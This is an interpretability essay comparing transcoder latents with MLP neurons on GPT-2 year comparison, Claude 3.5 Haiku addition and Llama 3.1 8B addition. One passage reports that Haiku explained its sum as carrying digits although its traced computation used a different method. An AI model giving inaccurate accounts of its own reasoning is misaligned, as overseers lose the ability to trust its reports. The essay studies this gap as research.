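The early advantage is real but not surprising. Counting latents and neurons equally is fair because each reads one direction and writes one direction, but the latents come from a much larger pool, and training rewards the transcoder for relying on only a few of them. The advantage in accuracy must disappear when every unit is included, because the full set of neurons is the layer itself, while the full transcoder only approximates it.

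The drop at latent 5315 shows a weakness in ranking by variance. High variance means that a latent's activation depends on the start year, but the latent may still push the answer in the wrong direction. A latent that lowers the score also isn't necessarily a transcoder error. GPT-2 gives low probability to end years far in the future, so something in the model must reduce their probability, and a latent that accurately describes this part could lower the score.

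### A cross-layer transcoder for the whole model

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses one cross-layer transcoder for all 12 layers of GPT-2. The transcoder has 49,152 latents per layer, or 589,824 in total, with an L0 of 79. Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens of web text and reports a token accuracy of 59%, so it approximates GPT-2 fairly loosely.

The researchers chose latents from a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They built an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influence one another and the output on that prompt. For each of the ten highest-scoring next tokens they took the 16 latents with the largest influence, which gave 160 before they removed duplicates. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and recorded how much each chosen latent raised or lowered every end year. A cross-layer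 latent writes to several layers, so they added up its decoder directions first. The latents they describe are a hand-picked subset with clear or interesting patterns:

| Latent | Start years on which it acts | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | almost any | above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 407684 | almost any | above about 15 |
| 451291 | many, but not all | mainly above 39 |
| 402486 | below 27 | the same low range |
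| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 | around 11 |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |
| 475549 | mostly those ending in 1 | those ending in 2 |

Latent 425104 had the largest influence on the answer 18. It promotes 62 even when the start year is 90, so it does not seem to compare the two years. In ordinary text, it fires most strongly just before later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. It may be detecting that a later year is coming next. That is true of every prompt in the test, so its activation would probably change little with the start year.

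At the other extreme, latent 461858 activates only when the start year is between 6 and 14. It promotes end years from 10 to about 30 and suppresses larger ones, so it covers both the lower limit on the end year and the usual length of a war. The idealised calculation predicts something close to this for a sparse dictionary, a latent that covers roughly one decade of start years.

Latent 402486 promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones. Goodfire presents this as working against the task, but it may help. For a start year of 11, GPT-2 favours years up to about 1730. If 407684 suppresses everything below 15 and 402486 suppresses much later years, the years left are roughly the ones GPT-2 favours. Goodfire shows the latents one at a time, whereas Hanna and colleagues also added up the contributions of the neurons they studied. Adding up the latents' contributions would show whether they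 produce a cutoff together, and ablating them in GPT-2 would show whether the model depends on what they describe.

### Parity and other digit patterns

Latent 399423 ranked sixth of 146 by its influence on the answer 20, although comparing years does not require knowing whether they are odd or even. When the start year is odd, the latent raises the model's scores for even end years and lowers them for odd ones. In ordinary text, it fires most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as on the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire concludes that the latent represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case. A few top examples and one template are weak evidence for this. A better test would be whether the latent also fires when the text contrasts two numbers of the same parity.

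Latent 475549 is easier to explain. It fires before a 2 in numbered lists, dates and legal formatting, so it seems to encode the pattern that 2 often follows 1. In the year prompts, it favors 12 or 22 after a start year such as 11 or 21. It resembles the successor heads in Pythia, which turn a number into the next one.

Another latent, 456115, promotes end years that are multiples of 5 and suppresses those ending in 1, 4, 6 and 9. A wave of period 2.5 would produce this pattern, because it equals 1 at multiples of 5, −0.81 at their immediate neighbours, and 0.31 at the remaining digits. A wave of period 5 would instead be lowest at 2, 3, 7 and 8. Zhou and colleagues found a strong wave of period 2.5 in the larger GPT-2-XL. The match is suggestive, but a model would also learn to favour 1715 over 1714 from people's preference for round years.

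The transcoder has to predict everything the MLP layers write, including what makes GPT-2 give some valid years higher probability than others. This helps explain why parity and last-digit latents would take part in a task where only size matters, which sparse training alone does not explain.

### How different the latents are from the neurons

Goodfire finds a less clean pattern in the transcoder latents than in the neurons. The most influential latents depend less on the start year, several others act only on narrow ranges, and the parity and digit latents have no clear counterpart among the neurons.

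Part of this contrast arises because Goodfire generously describes its three comparison neurons as showing clear greater-than behaviour. Hanna and colleagues say that single neurons do not, and the formula above supports them. They also found a neuron that, much like latent 425104, promotes late years almost regardless of the start year. The latents' narrower ranges are a more convincing difference. The neuron that goes silent for start years from 10 to 50 is still active on about half the range, while latent 461858 acts on nine years and latent 349410 on one.

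Even latent 349410 responds to more than the number 11. In ordinary text it fires before many numbers under 30, in timestamps, dates and forum posts. Goodfire suggests that the mismatch may arise because it analyzed each latent in isolation, ignoring interactions. That can't be the whole explanation, since the zeros for other start years mean that the latent itself was inactive on those prompts. A threshold effect seems more likely. If the wording of the war prompt activates the latent only weakly, an 11 may add just enough to take it over the threshold, while other contexts may need no 11. A tuning curve from one template can therefore make a broader latent look number-specific.

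Hanna and colleagues left open whether GPT-2 has a general way to compare numbers or something closer to a lookup table, and placed it somewhere in between. The same circuit handles prices and number sequences, but GPT-2 also wrongly predicts a later year when the prompt says that a war *ended* in 17YY and *started* in 17. The narrow latents are relevant to this question, and Goodfire remarks that latents like 349410 look like special-case lookups. But they are weak evidence about GPT-2, because a sparsity penalty would favour narrow latents even if the model computed the comparison smoothly.

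### Whether other years have similar latents

Based on 461858, Goodfire suggests that many similar latents exist for other start years, each covering its own narrow range. If so, the transcoder divides the year comparison among many latents.

Using a single prompt affects this inference. Every latent in the table with a limited set of start years has 11 in that set, because a latent that is inactive on 1711 cannot influence the answer to 1711. A latent for start years from 60 to 70 therefore could not have appeared. Using a single prompt also inflates the importance of local latents. A latent that acts only on 11 has its full influence counted on this prompt, but its average influence over 100 start years would be a hundredth as large.

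The other two studies selected their units differently, so comparison with them is less direct. Hanna and colleagues averaged each neuron's effect over many start years. Dunefsky and colleagues used variance. If a latent is either off or on at a fixed strength, its variance is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of prompts on which it is on. A latent active on half the start years has about three times the variance of one active on nine of them, and about 25 times that of one active on a single year. A latent equally active on all of them has zero variance. Selecting by variance would therefore tend to miss both 425104 and 349410. Some of the difference between the neurons' broad patterns and the latents' narrow ones may come from the selection methods.

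Still, Goodfire's inference has some support. If latent 461858 were the only one of its kind, a randomly chosen start year would have had only a 9% chance of revealing it, so finding it on the first try makes it more likely that there are others. If each covered nine years, as this one does, it would take about eleven to cover the century.

Narrow latents are probably more common for start years early in the century, such as 1711, than for later ones, such as 1764. Numbers up to 31 are unusually common in text because they include hours and days of the month, and common numbers should be the first to get latents of their own. Consistent with this, latent 349410 fires before numbers under 30, and latent 402486 before numbers under 31. Goodfire's single prompt used 1711, so its result is weak evidence about 1764. Goodfire lists the single prompt as a limitation and suggests that combining several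 might remove distracting latents and give a cleaner circuit. But averaging over prompts would also hide the narrow latents, so a count should instead record every latent active at the final token for each of the 100 start years, and how many years each one covers.

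## Transcoder latents for two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When a model reads an addition problem, its latents can respond to combinations of the two numbers. The most detailed example is 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues traced this sum through their cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, then plotted the latents they found on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The model answers all of them correctly. It has a single token for each number up to 999, so a latent that fires on 36 and 56 is not just detecting a token "6".

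### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph, like the one Goodfire drew for the year comparison, has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the latents active on each token, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes. Each error node represents the part of an MLP layer's output on one token that the transcoder did not predict.

To build the graph, Ameisen and colleagues first make a substitute for the model that is valid only for this prompt. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and add its errors back as constants. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the denominators that the model used to rescale its vectors. This construction guarantees that the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original model, so the match is not evidence that the latents describe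 the model's mechanism correctly.

With these quantities fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's own threshold. A source latent $s$ contributes to a target latent $t$ by

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the summed weight of all direct paths from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, including paths through attention heads. The total $h_t$ also includes contributions from tokens and error nodes, and the target activates only if $h_t$ exceeds its threshold. Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing backward stops at them.

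Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and connections that most influence the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes but loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group latents with similar roles by hand and draw each group as one box, or "supernode". The resulting diagram for 36 + 59 is selective and leaves out latents that are necessary but uninformative, such as those that recognise a maths problem.

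### Reading an operand plot

The operand plot is the counterpart of a tuning curve for addition. It is a 100-by-100 grid showing how active a latent is on the "=" of every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=". Ameisen and colleagues took the format from Nikankin and colleagues' work on individual neurons.

A latent that depends on only one operand produces a horizontal or vertical stripe, because the other operand can take any value. A latent that depends on the sum produces a diagonal, since 36 + 59, 37 + 58 and 38 + 57 lie on one line. If the pattern repeats every ten cells, the latent responds to a last digit. A blurred patch or band suggests that it responds to approximate size. The table gives the patterns for ideal versions of the main latents in 36 + 59, and its last column shows which part of the number helix could supply each one.

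| What the latent responds to | Active region | Share of the 10,000 sums | Possible source in the helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second operand near 59 | one blurred stripe | varies | line or period 100 |
| Second operand ends in 9 | ten thin stripes | 10% | period 10 |
| Last digits 6 and 9, in either order | points repeating every ten cells | 2% | period 10 of both operands |
| About 36 plus about 60 | one blurred patch | varies | line or period 100 of both operands |
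| Sum ends in 5 | thin diagonals ten cells apart | 10% | period 10 of the sum |
| Sum near 92 | one blurred diagonal | varies | line or period 100 of the sum |
| Sum ends in 95 | one long and one very short diagonal | 1% | period 100 of the sum |

Operand plots can correct labels based on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled many of these latents from the passages that activated them, and made numerous mistakes. For example, they thought a latent for 6 + 9 responded to any sum ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next in the text. The operand plot easily distinguishes the two, because an ideal 6 + 9 latent is active on only a fifth of the sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling whether a latent responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the text.

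### From 36 and 59 to 95

The calculation starts on the tokens 36 and 59, where latents represent each operand's last digit, value and rough size. One latent fires on numbers ending in 6 and on "six" and "June". Gould and colleagues showed in Pythia that editing a month's vector along a digit direction sometimes changes which month the successor head promotes most. The Haiku latent is more direct evidence that months and numbers share a representation, because it is active on the word "June" itself.

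Attention heads carry this information to the "=" token. Some latents there still respond to one operand, such as "add something ending in 9" or "add something near 57". They feed lookup-table latents, which respond to a particular combination of operands. One responds to last digits of 6 and 9 and activates a latent for sums ending in 5. Another responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and activates a latent for sums near 92. These two sum latents, together with a third path of moderate precision, activate latents for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

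The latent labeled "near 92" responds to a range of sums that includes 95, so the label does not mean that the model has miscalculated. The rough path only has to distinguish 95 from 85 and 105, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is close enough. The circuit needs no separate step for carrying because the estimated total already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

The connections between latents suggest that the model uses the same circuit for sums other than 36 + 59. Part of each connection is a number that depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. These numbers are hard to interpret across the whole dictionary because many of the largest ones connect latents that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore kept only latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, latents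 for answers ending in 5 receive input from latents for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. These connections are better evidence of a general pattern than Goodfire's year-comparison latents, which all came from a single prompt.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same types of latent as before, with no sign of the method Haiku had described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process. Haiku can write 95 as one token, but other models may use carries when they write an answer one digit at a time, as Qwen3-4B does in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

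### Why addition needs an intermediate step

A latent for the sum cannot read the two operands directly. Suppose that it receives a contribution $u(a)$ from the first operand and $v(b)$ from the second, and fires when their total exceeds a threshold. For any such latent,

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If a latent adds a contribution from each operand and fires when the total exceeds a threshold, it cannot fire only on pairs that sum to 5. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a latent that fires on both of the first two must also fire on at least one of the others. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It applies to the model's neurons as well as to transcoder latents, so both need an intermediate step between the operands and the sum. Lookup-table latents provide this step.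 A complete table for last digits would need 55 of them if operand order did not matter, or 100 if it did.

By the same argument, a latent that reads the operands directly cannot fire on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 without also firing on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Lindsey and colleagues describe their latent as responding to both orders, so either it also depends on other latents on the "=" token, such as one that detects 9 + 9 and suppresses it, or it is less selective than its label suggests.

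But the constraint does not explain why each latent should respond to just one pair of digits. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the angles of the two operands on one of the helix's circles, and consider neurons that add a wave from each operand:

$$\cos(\alpha-\varphi) + \cos(\beta-\varphi) = 2\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}-\varphi\right)$$

Each neuron has its own fixed angle $\varphi$ and sets negative values to zero. The last factor depends only on the sum of the operands, so a weighted combination of several neurons can produce a wave that follows the sum. The method fails for pairs of digits opposite each other on the circle, such as 4 and 9 on the circle of period 10, so the model would need its other circles to add those. A circuit like this has an intermediate step but no table of digit pairs.

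A transcoder trained on such a circuit might still learn a table of digit pairs. About half of these neurons are active on any given sum, whereas the table needs only one active entry, so a sparsity penalty would favour the table. The table is also easy to compute from the same circles. A latent can align with 6 on the first operand's period-10 circle and with 9 on the second operand's. Its total input is then 2 for sums such as 36 + 59 and at most 1.81 for sums with any other pair of last digits, so a threshold between these values isolates the pair.

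Lookup-table latents may therefore explain how a model gets from the helices of two operands to the helix of their sum, a question Kantamneni and Tegmark left open. It is less certain whether Haiku itself stores separate entries for digit pairs. Nikankin and colleagues reported that neurons, which are not subject to a dictionary's sparsity penalty, already form a collection of exact and approximate heuristics about operands and results. This suggests that the general division into heuristics exists without the transcoder, though the transcoder may have made the individual pieces more selective.

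### How the latents compare with the helix

Neither Anthropic paper fits a helix to Haiku, so any comparison relies on the shapes in the operand plots. Ameisen and colleagues interpret their latents as precise and rough versions of the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles on each circle. They note that some important latents have operand plots similar to those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons.

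The latents match the helix most clearly at period 10. The circle with that period could supply the latents for the operands' last digits, for digit pairs and for the last digit of the sum. The main groups in the 36 + 59 diagram do not include latents for parity or for remainders on division by 5. Their absence is consistent with the helix, because the last digit determines both, but the diagram therefore gives no separate evidence for the circles of periods 2 and 5.

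The latent for sums ending in 95 matches a period of 100. It promotes 95 and other numbers with the same last two digits, whereas a latent based on magnitude would separate 95 from 195. The latents for rough size are more ambiguous, because they could come from either the line or the circle of period 100. Extending the operand plot to three-digit numbers would help distinguish the two, because a latent that depends only on the circle should fire on 136 as well as 36.

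The lookup-table latents have no equivalent in a code for single numbers because they depend on both operands. Neither 36 nor 59 alone determines whether the 6 + 9 latent should fire, so plotting that latent against only one operand would not show the condition it detects. The lookup-table latents resemble those that Wen and colleagues' account would predict for a column sum combined with a carry.

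Some other latents do not fit the helix at all. One promotes numbers that start with 9, and another promotes those that start with 95. The first latent's effect covers the range 90 to 99 and also extends to 900 and above. No wave has this pattern, because the active stretches get ten times longer with each added digit. Ameisen and colleagues consider such latents consistent with the helix being an approximation with some error. They also found a latent for "simple" numbers, which promotes small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Like GPT-2's preference for round years, it probably reflects how often people write these numbers.

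The transcoder splits addition among many latents, each active only under specific conditions. None of the labelled latents acts as a coordinate of the helix, which would rise steadily or oscillate across all the numbers. In Anthropic's smaller 18-layer test model, which has similar but less precise addition latents, Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 latents that are prominent on two-digit sums. This is far more than the 55 entries of a units table, though the total covers many layers and probably includes latents for other parts of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the most compact way to split up the calculation, and that some of the less important, roughly periodic latents may be artefacts of the periodic number code.

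### Testing the circuit by intervention

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed one group of latents at a time in Haiku itself and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer. They set each latent in the group to the negative of its original activation, because setting it to zero often has too little effect. They suspect the effect is too small because the latents capture only part of the mechanism.

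The two main paths were largely separate. Suppressing the latents for an operand's last digit also suppressed the latents for 6 + 9, for sums ending in 5 and for sums ending in 95, but left the latent for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the latents for rough size disrupted the rough-size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

The answers changed in a less orderly way. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for 6, Haiku answered 98 with high confidence, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

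Negative activations make these digits even harder to interpret. A transcoder latent never has a negative activation, so the intervention adds a vector that the latent could not produce. If the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 have equal radii, the digits least similar to 6 are 3 and 9. Reversing the 6 could therefore push the model towards 9 + 9 even if nothing in the circuit adds 9 to itself. The same calculation for 9 predicts an answer of 92 or 98, so it does not explain 91 either.

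Suppressing the 6 + 9 latents spread the likely answers over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the latent for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely. Both results fit the idea that the rough path remains and gives only an approximate answer.

The effects on other latents are weaker evidence than the effects on the answer, because the method for changing a latent keeps attention patterns fixed and partly guarantees the direct effects that the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues also chose, for each group, the range of layers in which suppression had the largest effect. Effects that pass through several steps, such as a change in the answer, are more informative. Even these effects do not show that Haiku uses a table of digit pairs, since a vector for 6 + 9 would also shift the answer if the model represented the last digit of the sum on a smooth circle.

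### Addition outside explicit sums

The 6 + 9 latent also fires in text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it firing in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be minute 45. It also fired in a cost table where the amounts rose by about 9,000 from 26,880. In both cases, the expected 5 comes from adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, at least after rounding.

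Predicting the year in a journal citation is a less obvious case of addition. One passage cites volume 36 of *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the publication year, 1995. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year equals 1959 plus the volume number, but 1959 does not appear in the citation. The graph contained five recognisable latents from ordinary addition, one group of latents for journals founded around 1960, and another group for journals founded in years ending in 0. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 latents with latents for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

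The 6 + 9 latent can therefore use a number that the model recalls from its knowledge of a journal, as well as digits in the text. Ameisen and colleagues tested twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Latents also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. The 6 + 9 latent has not split by context to that extent, since it is active on explicit sums, tables and citations even in a dictionary of 30 million latents. The operand plots cannot show how common such generality is, because every prompt in them has the same wording.

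In other problems, the sum is only an intermediate result. For the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly predicts 27. Its latents for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but they also feed a path that uses 9 in the multiplication. Latents that respond to the type of expression help favour this second path. Promoting the next token directly is therefore only one of the ways the same addition latents can be used.

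### Errors and missing attention

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are success cases. Even in those cases, the diagrams cover only a small part of the mechanism. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average L0 of 235. These averages are not specific to addition, so they do not measure how much of the addition the latents miss. If Haiku did part of its addition using smooth waves that the transcoder failed to reproduce, that part would appear only as error nodes.

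The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information attention heads bring to the "=" token but not why they attend to the operands. This matters little for 36 + 59, where the prompt contains only two numbers and an obvious instruction, but more for the journal citation, where the model has to recognise that the volume number belongs in an addition at all. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does so.

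A cross-layer transcoder can also merge several of the model's steps into one. The parallelogram constraint limits this for addition, because the transcoder needs at least one step between the operands and the sum. But it could still compress a longer chain of broad, overlapping neurons into a single lookup-table latent. In the 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues compared how small changes spread through the original model and through its substitute. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

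## Transcoder latents compared with the addition neurons of Llama 3.1 8B

Addition latents can be compared with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but not yet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because nobody has published an account of Haiku's neurons. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced much of Llama's addition to 28 neurons in one MLP layer in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, without using a sparse dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) then searched three transcoders of the same layer for latents that perform the same function in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Most of the latents they found were close copies of neurons, but the paper's ablation results are puzzling.

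### Finding the sum in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, as well as questions such as which month comes six months after August. To find where the model stores the answer, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace of the residual stream that holds one quantity. The method is a form of activation patching that copies only part of a vector, for example from a run on 6 + 8 into a second run on 20 + 15. If the columns of the matrix $R$ are perpendicular directions that span the subspace, the new vector is

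$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

where $h_o$ is the original vector in the second run and $h_c$ is the vector from the first. Training adjusts $R$, but not the model, until the second run outputs 14.

Swapping a 16-dimensional subspace on the "=" token after layer 18's MLP produced the intended sum for 96.6% of test pairs. Before that MLP, the researchers could swap either operand separately with 62% to 64% accuracy. Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the operands into a sum, although some of this may happen earlier. The researchers tried no subspace larger than 16 dimensions, so the sum may occupy more.

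Linear probes for the sum worked well at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These six periods need only 11 dimensions, one for period 2 (parity) and two for each of the others. The remaining dimensions of the subspace may represent something else.

Llama uses the same layer to answer questions about months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations in the subspace from this question into an addition prompt, Llama tended to output 14 and sometimes 114, which has the same position as 14 on all six circles. The method also recovered the correct sum from 63% of the month questions that Llama had answered wrongly. Llama can apparently compute a sum of 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to convert it into a month.

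Llama 3.1 8B also relies on the 28 neurons for weekdays, but it is unclear which number corresponds to each day. Monday behaved like 5 in one experiment, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. In a different model, Gould and colleagues' digit latents failed on weekdays.

Feucht and colleagues also changed answers by rotating the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the same work, acknowledges that the account is incomplete for this reason. Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, independently repeated the experiment and got better results for months with a factor of 5 (79% instead of 66%). The circles influence the answer, but we can learn little from such large changes about how much the model normally relies on them.

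### The 28 addition neurons

To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output direction $d$ lies in the 16-dimensional subspace:

$$\omega(d) = \frac{\|R^{\top}d\|}{\|d\|}$$

A random direction would score about 0.06. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. At that threshold, only 16% of a direction's squared length needs to lie in the subspace, so these neurons may also write other information.

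Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 24.1%, and reversing their signs lowered it to 3.0%. When the researchers kept these neurons and zeroed all the others in the layer, accuracy was still 86.4%. Most of the new errors involved two large operands, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Neurons that share a period jointly determine the position on that circle. The neurons with a period of 5, for example, write in several directions, and their combined output points roughly to the correct remainder. Two neurons handle parity, and zeroing only those two on the month questions moved probability towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

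Llama's neurons also have a feature that GPT-J's lack. Each one multiplies two readings of its input $x$:

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, and $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's "gate" and "up" directions. This helps with addition because the product of a wave in one operand and a wave in the other contains a wave in their sum:

$$\cos\alpha\,\cos\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(\alpha+\beta) + \cos(\alpha-\beta)\right]$$

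Other neurons can cancel the unwanted wave in the difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate such products in GPT-J.

On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons come close to this scheme. One reading mostly tracks the starting time, and the other the number of hours to add. On plain addition, both readings depend on both operands in every neuron. The product of the two readings still contains the useful term, but more unwanted terms have to cancel.

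### Heuristics and waves

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) described arithmetic neurons as a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the operands or the result. For example, it classified one neuron in layer 30 under two heuristics, results from 4 to 6 and the digit pattern 005, because the neuron promotes tokens such as "5", "05" and "005". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) lists the main types of heuristic as ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of results.

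These heuristics and the waves may partly describe the same neurons. The classification uses the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, so the peaks of a wave can look like a heuristic. A wave of period 100 is above half its maximum on 33 consecutive numbers, which looks like a range, and a wave of period 10 is above half on three neighbouring last digits, which looks like a rule about remainders. The neuron in layer 30 is harder to explain as a wave, because "005" and "05" resemble "5" as text as well as in value.

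The 28 neurons also account for only part of Llama's arithmetic. Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons in each layer from 16 onwards of Llama 3 8B, using equations, word problems and Python code. The overlap between the three formats was greatest when the researchers kept 50 to 100 neurons per layer. They kept neurons that affected the answer, whereas Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by where the neurons write their output, so the counts are not directly comparable.

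*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track digits of the sum, including one for the units digit in layer 21 and one for the tens digit in layer 28. This order makes sense if layer 18 represents the sum on circles and later neurons extract its digits from them. The neurons resemble some of Haiku's addition latents, so a latent for sums ending in 5 could reflect a distinction already present in the model.

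### Latents that copy neurons

A transcoder latent is neuron-aligned if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same MLP neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call such latents "neuron features" and mostly require both cosine similarities to be above 0.6 or 0.7.

A latent has one encoder direction, but a neuron in Llama has two input directions, so the comparison needs an extra step. When the gate reading is large and positive, SiLU barely changes it, and the neuron's activation is approximately

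$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\big((u+g)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((u-g)\cdot x\big)^2\right]$$

A neuron's activation is therefore strongly positive when $x$ aligns with $u+g$, and strongly negative when $x$ aligns with $u-g$ or its reverse. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these two cases as separate units with opposite output directions. Because a latent's activation cannot be negative, a transcoder needs both units to copy a neuron that takes both signs, so the 28 addition neurons correspond to 56 signed neurons.

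Neuron-aligned latents are common in Llama. At layer 21, they make up 39% of a Llama Scope transcoder with 32,768 latents and 16% of one with 131,072. They fire much more often than other latents and account for 65% of all activations in the smaller transcoder and 59% in the larger one. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found them among latents for counting characters in a line.

To test which latents are stable, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed within each pair. They counted a latent as recurring if the other run had a latent with similar encoder and decoder directions. With 32,768 latents, about 94% of the neuron-aligned latents recurred, compared with about 9% of the others. With roughly a million latents, the shares were 91% and 1%.

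The result was different for JumpReLU transcoders. In one with 262,144 latents, about 67,000 recurred but only about 13,000 were neuron-aligned, so most of the stable latents were not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these other latents represent. Their paper also lists Llama Scope's transcoders as TopK in one place and JumpReLU in another, so it is unclear which result applies to them. Both labels may be fair if the transcoders were trained like Llama Scope's autoencoders, which start with TopK and then switch to a threshold.

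An unstable latent may still be meaningful. No set of points on a smooth circle is special, so two training runs could cover it equally well with different latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski raise this possibility but do not test it.

A second test compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between their responses was about 0.3, both for the whole transcoder and for its neuron-aligned latents alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining latents. This low similarity is better evidence against the remaining latents than their instability, because even unstable latents should reproduce the MLP's responses if they describe its computation well. The test covers only small changes, though, so these latents could still be useful for describing the effects of larger ones.

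### Fewer latents than sums

For the addition study, Shabalin and Piotrowski used their own TopK transcoder of layer 18 and two from Llama Scope. They selected latents whose decoder direction had an $\omega$ above 0.4, the same rule used to identify the neurons. The table compares the number of latents they found with the number of units in several possible descriptions of addition.

| Description or dictionary | Units |
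|---|---|
| Addition neurons, counted once per sign | 56 |
| Pairs of last digits, ignoring order | 55 |
| Operands from 1 to 100 | 100 |
| Sums from 2 to 200 | 199 |
| Llama Scope transcoder, 32,768 latents | 48 |
| Llama Scope transcoder, 131,072 latents | 87 |
| TopK transcoder, 262,144 latents | 50 |

None of the dictionaries has enough selected latents to give each sum its own. The selection rule probably did not miss many single-sum latents, because such a latent would have to write its sum's position on the circles. The number of selected latents also does not grow in proportion to dictionary width. The wider Llama Scope transcoder has four times as many latents as the narrower one but only 1.8 times as many that write the sum, and the widest of the three dictionaries has only 50 that do.

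However, we should expect few single-sum latents at this layer. The parallelogram constraint prevents a latent that reads the two operands separately from firing on just one sum, and layer 18 appears to receive the operands at least partly separately. Single-sum latents would be more likely in later layers, so the small counts are weak evidence that transcoders avoid number-specific latents in general.

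The counts also can't be used to tell copied neurons from a lookup table for last digits, because both descriptions have almost the same number of units. The activation patterns are more helpful. Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted latents from the wider Llama Scope transcoder on all pairs of operands from 1 to 99. For the latents that closely matched a neuron, the average correlation between the latent's grid and the neuron's was 0.78. If most of these latents were table entries such as 6 + 9, each would be active on only 2% of the grid, unlike neurons that follow a wave across all the sums.

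This differs from the outcome expected from the sparsity arithmetic for a number code on its own. A transcoder has to reproduce an MLP layer's output, which is already a sum of fixed directions weighted by neuron activations. If a small number of neurons produce most of the relevant output, copying them is a good solution even when each one fires on many different sums. The latents then divide the circles in the same places as the neurons.

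### The 63 aligned latents and the other 24

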